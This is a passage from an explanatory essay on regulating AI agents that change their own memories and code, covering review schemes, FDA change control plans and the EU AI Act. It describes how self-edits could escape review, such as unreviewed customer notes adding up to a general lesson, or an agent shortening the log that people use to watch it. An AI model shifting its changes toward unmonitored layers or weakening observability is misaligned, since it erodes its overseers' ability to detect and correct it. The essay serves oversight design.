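Testing a rule can also do damage. In the Self-Healing Harness, a rule takes effect while it is still being tested, so whenever the shop couldn't replay old cases, it would be testing the rule on real customers.

### Scrutiny that rises with the possible harm

A company could also drop the fixed line between text and code:

1. The harm from a bad change depends on how many decisions it affects and on how easily people can notice and reverse it.
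2. Whether the change is to text or to code predicts these things poorly.
3. People have time to review only a small share of changes.
4. Scrutiny should therefore rise with a change's reach and fall with its reversibility, whatever form the change takes.

Tallam defends a version of this, arguing that a company should review an agent as often as its deepest changing layer changes. Reviewing the prompt weekly is too slow if the agent's memories change every night. Tallam also separates permission to act from permission to change, since access controls on an agent's tools don't regulate what the agent becomes.

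Reviewing only the notes that affect refunds can save a lot of staff time. If the nightly job writes 60 notes and a person needs five minutes to check each one, checking them all takes five hours a day, while checking only the three that affect refunds takes 15 minutes. But someone or something has to pick out those three, and a classifier that misses one in ten would let about nine refund notes a month through without review.

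Predicting a change's reach is therefore the hard part, and the failure log shows how badly it can go wrong. Under Tallam's formula for oversight, which gives memory a score of 0.61, logging code that rarely changes (0.05), has full influence (1), and is easy to reverse and observe (0.9 each) would score

0.05 × 1 × (1 − 0.9) / (0.9 + 0.05) ≈ 0.005.

By that measure, using invented values for the logging code, the new, shorter log needs less than a hundredth of the oversight that memory needs. But people use the log to observe everything else. If the new log reduced the observability of memory from 0.55 to 0.20, memory's score would rise from 0.61 to 1.46. The company can correct for this by also counting how a change affects people's ability to observe the rest of the agent. Anything people use to watch or restore the agent would then get the strictest review, which in practice creates a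 small protected core.

Tallam expects that uneven scrutiny will also tend to shift change toward the layers people monitor less. Suppose the shop reviews general refund lessons but not notes about individual customers. "Mrs Keller does not need a receipt" would be saved without review, and enough such notes would amount to a general lesson that customers do not need receipts. This can happen without any agent planning it, because the notes that escape review are the ones that remain.

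Tallam proposes comparing the agent's behaviour with a fixed baseline at regular intervals, as well as reviewing individual edits. The shop could give the agent the same 100 refund requests every month and count how many it grants.

### Changes agreed in advance

Regulators have had to deal with products that change after approval, and their answer rests on a different argument:

1. Approving an agent once tells people little about later versions, and approving every change separately takes too long.
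2. Developers can often foresee what kinds of change they will want and how to test them.
3. A reviewer can judge those limits and tests before the agent goes into use.
4. Changes within the agreed plan may therefore go ahead, and anything else needs new approval.

The clearest model comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices. Its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and their likely impact. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to sell the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying again for each one. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also explains when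 a change still requires a new application.

A similar plan for the shop's forgetting rule might allow a retention period of 60 to 365 days. It would require testing each change on a replay of old tickets that include repeat complaints, and would list the main danger as failing to recognise a recurring fault. The agent could then adjust the period whenever the new value passed the test.

The European Union's AI Act takes a comparable approach to "high-risk" systems. Their providers must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. CERRE sets out the definition in Article 3(23), under which a change is a substantial modification if both of these hold:

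- The initial assessment did not foresee or plan for it.
- It affects compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it changes the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

Article 43(4), as given on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if the same company keeps using the system. If a system continues to learn in use, a change to it does not count as substantial if the provider determined the change at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

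None of this depends on whether a change is to text or to code. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives a new software architecture as an example of a change that may require reassessment. It describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". An agent that rewrites its own nightly job could fit either description, so whether it needs reassessment depends largely on what its provider declared. CERRE suggests that regulators look at new tools, agent scaffolding and system prompts that unlock new capabilities, a list that again includes both text and code.

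The two sets of rules differ in their force and coverage:

| | FDA change control plan | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Agents covered | Those that are AI-enabled medical devices, or part of one | Those in high-risk uses such as hiring or education, and those that serve as safety components of certain regulated products |
| Who checks the plan | The FDA | The provider itself for most of the listed uses, and an outside body for some systems |
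| Status in December 2026 | Final guidance since August 2025 | In force, but the high-risk rules don't apply yet |

The term "new approval" overstates the European rule, because outside biometrics, a company whose system falls under one of the listed uses checks its own compliance. A plan that no independent party has read protects customers less than one the FDA has reviewed.

The European Union's Digital Omnibus, an amending law, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It replaced the third paragraph of Article 43 but left the fourth, which covers modification, unchanged. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the new starting dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Guidelines on what counts as a substantial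 modification were still in preparation in June 2026.

Neither regime would ordinarily cover the shop's agent. It isn't a medical device, and handling coffee machine returns isn't in any of the high-risk areas that the law firm Arthur Cox lists, which include employment, essential services and law enforcement. If the shop also used the agent to rank applicants for warehouse jobs, the agent would become a high-risk system and the shop would take on the provider's duties.

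### Whether a plan can cover unknown code

A rule about planned changes is hard to apply to an agent's code because nobody knows in advance what the agent will write. A plan that lists exact changes will exclude most repairs to unexpected faults, while one that permits "any code that passes the test" hardly limits the agent and leaves the reviewer approving only the test. CERRE notes that providers can choose how much their initial assessment covers, which gives them a reason to make it broad.

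A plan can avoid both extremes by setting limits for a whole class of changes. It can name the files the agent may edit, the data the new code may read, the actions that code may never take and the test it must pass. This works well for changes to the rules about what the agent forgets, but less well for a fault like the swapped conversations that MOSS's developers worry about, because nobody can predict which file will need repair.

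A change can also stay within its plan and still cause harm elsewhere. CERRE imagines a hospital with several AI systems from different vendors. One estimates the risk of surgery, and another uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. The first vendor makes a planned update that improves the estimates for elderly patients. The alarm system hasn't changed, but it now receives scores outside the range its vendor tested, and it may miss patients who are getting worse. The shop would have the same problem if its payment company used the number of past complaints to detect fraud and the agent began deleting those complaints. A plan therefore has to identify who else relies on the part that changes.

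General-purpose assistants usually have no initial high-risk assessment to compare a change with, and CERRE considers the Act a poor fit for agents that drift into high-risk work through their own actions. CERRE also warns against a definition so broad that companies stop improving their systems. Apple, Microsoft and Booking.com, which would benefit from a narrow definition, were among the members that gave support or input to the series in which the analysis appeared. The concern is still reasonable, because a company that must repeat a costly assessment after every repair may leave known faults in place.

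### The three changes compared

The table gives each proposal's verdict on whether a change may take effect.

| Proposal | Refund lesson | Forgetting rule | New failure log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memories only | Yes | No | No |
| Bounded settings and parts | Yes | Yes, if the designers provided for it | No |
| Protected core | Yes, if it passes the gate | Yes, if it passes the gate | Only if a person applies it |
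| Scrutiny by possible harm | Only after a test and a person's approval | After a test if old complaints go to an archive, with a person's approval if deletion is permanent | Only after the strictest review |
| Agreed plan | Yes, if the plan covers such lessons and the lesson passes the plan's test | Yes, on the same conditions | Only with new approval, unless the plan covers it |

The memory-only rule lets the refund lesson through without any check, even though it looks the most cautious of the five. That could be a more expensive mistake than a bad forgetting rule. If the lesson produces ten unjustified refunds a week at 80 euros each, and the shop takes three weeks to notice, it loses 2,400 euros, all in refunds too small for the payment check to block. A bad forgetting rule might take an engineer an afternoon to fix if the forgotten memories are archived.

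The proposals come closest to agreement on the failure log. None lets the agent start using the new log on its own authority unless a plan allowed it in advance, and a careful reviewer would be unlikely to accept such a plan. This is because a team that lets the agent change only its memories needs the log to find bad notes, and a team with a protected core or an agreed plan needs it to judge whether its tests still work. The agent could still draft the new code for an engineer to install, perhaps with the original lines stored underneath the shorter version.

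Archiving complaints after 90 days would remove much of the disagreement about forgetting. The agent would stop seeing them, but staff could bring them back if the rule turned out badly. Supporters of every proposal except the memories-only one could accept that, given a suitable setting or plan. But archiving would defeat part of the purpose if the shop wanted to forget complaints to protect its customers' privacy.

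### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Supporters of a memory-only rule and supporters of a protected core disagree partly about a fact, namely how much more harm an agent does when it can also edit code. Researchers have compared the gains from the two permissions on the same agent more directly than they have compared the harms. A company could give copies of one agent different permissions, send them the same kind of tickets and have staff count the unjustified refunds. To detect a rise from 1% to 2% of tickets with the usual error rates (a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing the rise), each copy would need about

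(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / 0.01² ≈ 2,300 tickets.

The shop handles that many tickets in six days. But one bad lesson can affect many of them, so the shop would need several separate runs before it could trust the difference.

Matching scrutiny to possible harm depends on people being able to predict how far a change will reach before it runs. To test this, engineers could rate the expected reach of 100 proposed edits, then replay old tickets to see how many answers each edit changed. If the ratings were little better than guesses, a crude line between notes and code might work better.

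The case for bounded settings and agreed plans depends on how often a useful repair falls outside the limits. The shop may already have records of this. If engineers fixed 50 faults last year and 45 of the fixes were corrected notes or adjusted settings, letting the agent change more than those would add little. If half of the fixes were in message routing and tool code, limiting the agent to notes and settings would leave the engineers with much of their old work.

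Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same figures. A stricter gate prevents some unjustified refunds but also delays repairs that would help customers who deserve a refund, and the shop has to decide how to weigh these effects. It also has to decide how much evidence to keep when keeping more reduces its customers' privacy, and no experiment can settle that.

Who bears the loss also matters. When the shop pays too many refunds, it mostly loses its own money, so it is fair to let it choose its own rule. A rejected job applicant or a hospital patient bears the consequences of someone else's decision to let an agent change itself, and usually can't inspect or refuse the agent. That is a good reason to require outside approval for a hiring or hospital agent, even if its error rate is no higher than that of the shop's agent.
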